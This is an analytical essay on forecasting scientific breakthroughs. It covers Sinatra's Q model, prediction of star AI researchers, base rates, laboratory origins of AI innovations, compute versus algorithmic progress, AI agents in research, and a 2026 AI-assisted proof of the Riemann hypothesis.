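Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years, and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. The physicists' best papers tended to come in the first 20 years of their careers, but changes in how much they published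 explain this, since the pattern stayed the same when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the papers within each career.

They then modelled a paper's ten-year citations as the product of two numbers:

$$c_{10} = Q_i \times p$$

Here p is the potential of the project, which the model treats as luck, and Qᵢ is scientist i's lasting ability to get more or less out of a project. For someone with many papers, Q is approximately

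$$Q_i = e^{\langle \ln c_{10} \rangle_i - \mu_p}$$

where the first term in the exponent is the average logarithm of the scientist's citation counts, and μₚ is the average logarithm of p, about 0.92 for these physicists. If a physicist has 20 papers and the average logarithm corresponds to 10 citations, Q is 10/e^0.92, or about 4.0. If one of those papers had received 16 times as many citations, Q would rise only to about 4.6, so a single hit has little effect on it.

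Q was stable over a career. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by Q also picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, h-index or number of papers. *Author Impact* (2020), a survey of ways to predict researchers' success, notes that most other methods offer forecasts without an explanation.

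The model nevertheless implies that individual hits are very hard to forecast. According to its fitted values, differences in Q account for about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of citations, and luck accounts for the rest. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the 2.3% of physicists with the highest Q would write about 29% of the papers that reach 200 citations in ten years, but fewer than 1% of their own papers would get that far.

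Q may also measure something other than ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model that leaves out talent can produce the same pattern, if researchers copy many of their references from earlier papers and favor references to people who are already well cited. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what causes differences in Q, and that education, employer or field could contribute. If Q partly reflects fame, it may be better at forecasting who will receive credit than who will make a discovery.

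The timing of hits may be less random than the physicists' careers suggest. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's best works tend to come in a streak, which can start at any time and lasts about four years for scientists. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to someone who has just had a success. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the Q model also fits careers outside science, so it probably isn't specific to physics.

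Even so, Q is little help in judging newcomers. Sinatra and colleagues needed about 20 of a scientist's papers to estimate it to within 10%, and Alex Krizhevsky had published only a handful before he won the ImageNet contest.

### Predicting stars in AI

Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024), in *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to identify rising stars from their first five years of work. They studied 9,391 authors whose first AI paper appeared between 2006 and 2010. They defined a rising star as someone whose h-index grew over the next five years by at least three standard deviations more than average.

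On average, future stars published 2.8 papers in their first five years, compared with 1.25 for the others, and worked with about twice as many co-authors. The best of four machine learning models had an AUC of 0.75 on authors who started in 2010, whom it had not seen in training. Given a random star and a random non-star, the model gives the star the higher score 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

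The definition of a star is generous. Some researchers qualified because their h-index rose by only three in five years, which is a much smaller achievement than changing a field. Shirouyeh and colleagues also searched for papers using the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning", none of which appears in the title or abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. Weighted degree centrality, a measure of network position that reflects how often an author works with the same people, was still among the three most important features in the forecasts, although Jie and colleagues found that centrality barely improved their predictions of citations.

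### Why most alarms are false

Important advances are so rare that even an accurate model would mostly pick the wrong people. Let b be the share of researchers who will succeed, s the share of those people whom the model correctly flags, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who go on to succeed is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose one researcher in 1,000 will produce a major advance, or 100 out of 100,000. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 90 people correctly and 4,995 wrongly. Fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would produce a major advance.

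| Method, applied to 100,000 researchers | Successes found | False alarms | Share of the list that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of successes, wrongly flags 5% of others | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| AUC of 0.75, wrongly flags 5% of others | about 24 | 4,995 | 0.5% |
| Random choice of 5,000 people | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |

The middle row assumes that the scores of successful and unsuccessful researchers follow bell curves of equal width. A model as accurate as the one for AI stars would do five times better than chance but still be wrong about 199 of every 200 people it picked.

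A list of flagged researchers could help a funder who can afford to support thousands of people, but it would be nearly useless for forecasting who will make the next breakthrough. It becomes more useful when the pool is smaller. If one person in a team of 100 will produce the advance, someone the first model flags has about a 15% chance of being that person. Knowing which team to watch therefore helps more than a better model of individuals.

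### A back-test on 2012 and 2017

A fair test of the forecasting claim has to fix the list of leading researchers before the advance. One could take the 100 most cited AI researchers at the end of 2011 and look for the three people behind the network that won ImageNet in 2012, then do the same at the end of 2016 for the eight people who wrote the transformer paper. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but these people's careers are documented well enough to give a rough answer.

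Geoffrey Hinton would almost certainly have been on the 2011 list because of backpropagation, but Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students, would not. The list would also have included Vladimir Vapnik, who developed support vector machines, and David Lowe, whose method for describing small patches of an image was part of the system that came second in 2012. A forecaster could not have told from citations which of the people on the list to believe.

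Following Hinton's work would not have shown forecasters which of his ideas would succeed. In 2011 he and two students, including Krizhevsky, published a forerunner of capsule networks, which the field never adopted.

A 2016 list of the field's most influential researchers would probably have included nobody who developed the transformer. Noam Shazeer had spent most of his career at Google and published little, Łukasz Kaiser had started as a logician, and Aidan Gomez was an undergraduate on an internship. In April 2016, *Science* reported that the search engine Semantic Scholar had ranked Michael Jordan of Berkeley the most influential computer scientist. Jordan works mainly on statistical methods and had no part in the transformer.

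A looser rule would add everyone who had co-authored a paper with someone on the list. It would have included Kaiser, who had written a paper with Hinton, but a list of 100 people with 50 co-authors each could grow by up to 5,000 names.

| Forecast made the year before | ImageNet winner, 2012 | Transformer, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most cited AI researchers | Hinton, but not his two co-authors | None of the eight authors |
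| The laboratory with the most computing power | Wrong, if that was Google | Right, if that was Google |
| The laboratory with a recent related success | Right: Hinton's, for speech recognition | Partly right: Google used attention in translation, but Montreal introduced it |

The forecasts based on laboratories did somewhat better, but two advances are too few to give a success rate, and I count both as important only because we know what happened next.

 

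### Which laboratories produced earlier innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) makes a larger test possible. It lists 36 innovations that Meta used to build Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used to build DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. They range from the transformer to ways of splitting a training run across thousands of chips. Barnett chose them because the developers used them, regardless of citation counts.

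Companies produced 29 of the 36 and universities seven. Sorting them by the authors' main employer, which takes some judgement when authors from several places worked together, gives this division:

| Origin | Innovations |
|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 7 |
| Meta | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 5 |
| Nvidia | 3 |
| Microsoft | 3 |
| Five other companies | 5 |
| Universities | 7 |

Five companies therefore account for two-thirds of the list. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, which inflates the totals for Meta and DeepSeek. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft still account for 13 of the 25 entries that remain when those two are excluded. OpenAI has only one entry, but its models are closed, so the catalogue would miss anything it did not publish. The catalogue also leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

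Before 2024, organisations were twice as good a guide as individuals to where the next innovation in the catalogue would come from, although Google alone employed thousands of researchers. Of the 27 innovations that followed the first one and appeared before 2024, seven had an author who was already in the catalogue. Rico Sennrich, for example, helped to develop both a standard way of splitting words into pieces and a faster way of keeping a network's signals in range. Fourteen of the 27 came from an organisation that was already in the catalogue, even counting DeepMind separately from Google. The entries from 2024 are less informative because several come from company reports with very long author lists.

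Computing power is a weaker guide to where these ideas come from than one might expect. The transformer needed only eight chips, and Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with eight or fewer Nvidia H100 chips. These estimates cover only published experiments, not failed attempts. But the computing power behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5 times a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. If this continues, fewer groups will be able to afford the experiments, and computing power should become a better predictor of where new ideas come from.

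### Scale and ideas

AI models improve because companies spend more computing power on them and because better methods get more out of each calculation. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about 3 each year. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year over a similar period. If the computing power grows by a factor g each year, the share of progress that comes from ideas, measured in logarithms, is

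$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3 + \ln g}$$

This is 44% when g is 4 and 41% when g is 5. On these figures, someone who ignored researchers and only extended the trend in spending would have predicted more than half of the progress.

However, the two sources of progress are hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Others in the literature added a further factor of less than 10, so the total gain was under 100 times.

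Most of the rest came from replacing long short-term memory networks with transformers, a change whose value depends on scale. Suppose that error falls as C^(−α) for the older networks and C^(−β) for transformers, where C is the computing power and β is larger than α. To match a transformer trained with computing power C, the older network needs C^(β/α), so the transformer's advantage is

$$\text{gain}(C) = C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

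If β/α were 1.25, the transformer would be 10 times more efficient at 10⁴ units of computing power and 100 times more efficient at 10⁸. The gain from the eight authors' idea therefore kept growing as other people used more computing power. When they included this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,930 times.

Their result suggests that progress in ideas is even more concentrated than Barnett's catalogue implies, since one of the 36 innovations contributed most of the gain. This supports the forecasting claim, but a forecaster who saw only small experiments in 2017 would have badly underestimated that innovation.

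### Gaps in the map of ideas

Another approach is to forecast which ideas people will combine, whoever does it. In *Filling holes in science draws collective attention*, Luo and Evans (2026) placed the concepts of 19 disciplines on a mathematical map, with concepts that researchers often use together close to each other. They then looked for holes in the map and checked whether any paper had filled them by combining the surrounding concepts.

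Papers had filled 73.5% of the simplest holes, which lie between two concepts, compared with 8.1% of the holes that needed three concepts at once and only 0.2% of those that needed four. Larger holes were less likely to close in each of the next five years, so the map has some predictive value. But it is easy to forecast that someone will connect two neighbouring ideas, and forecasters would most like to predict the rarer combinations.

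In the natural and empirical sciences, papers that filled more complex holes were more likely to be highly cited. In computer science this advantage shrank as the holes became more complex, so filling a hole is a weaker sign of importance there. The transformer would also have been hard to find on a map of these holes, because its main step was to remove recurrence, not to combine new ideas. Computer science has concentrated on fewer topics since 2017, so the most surprising combinations may now lie outside the areas most researchers watch.

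### Research by AI agents

AI agents could change how much one researcher can steer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

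Researchers' use of AI agents is very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while the heaviest users reached $23,000. If 10% of researchers used the higher amount and the rest used the median, that 10% would direct about half of the agents' work. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that a few researchers ran many agents while most ran few. People still had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded.

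AI agents may let fewer people steer more research. They don't need to be persuaded that a question is worth studying, so a researcher with a large budget can use them to do work that would once have required recruiting a team. Differences in judgement between researchers would then matter more, because each good or bad choice would affect more experiments.

But cheap labour doesn't remove other limits. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's charts show the number of experiments per researcher levelling off while the use of agents rose about tenfold from July. If computing power limits experiments, the people who allocate it, such as Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, would still steer OpenAI's research more than the people with the most agents. But the trend may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant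 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he found with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes him as a serious number theorist and a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

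The proof could be a sign that individuals will matter more. A single mathematician chose one of the hardest problems in the subject and guided work that might once have taken a large team or several generations. Many other mathematicians had access to strong models in 2026, but none published a proof first.

Alpöge's proof could equally be a sign that the model mattered more than the person. Zvi Mowshowitz reported him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If a hundred other number theorists could have found the proof with the same model and budget, he brought it forward by a matter of months, however much credit he receives. As an Anthropic employee, he may also have had more computing power than mathematicians elsewhere, so their failure to find a proof doesn't show that he was hard to replace.

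An experiment could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could give 100 mathematicians the same model, budget and set of open problems, then compare the results. If most of them solved the same problems, the model would explain most of the success. If a few solved far more than the others, choosing and guiding would still be scarce skills.

How the proof affects other mathematicians also depends on its form. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans. Mathematicians can rely on the result at once, because many published theorems assume the hypothesis is true, but they can't easily learn a method from 17 million lines of code. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, which may make the proof's ideas easier to extract and so give it more influence on what people try next.

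A forecaster could have predicted the company more easily than the person. Alpöge's employer would have been on a list of the three companies with the strongest models, but he would almost certainly have been missing from a list of the most cited mathematicians. The company's advantage may be brief, since rivals have recently matched each other's AI advances within months.
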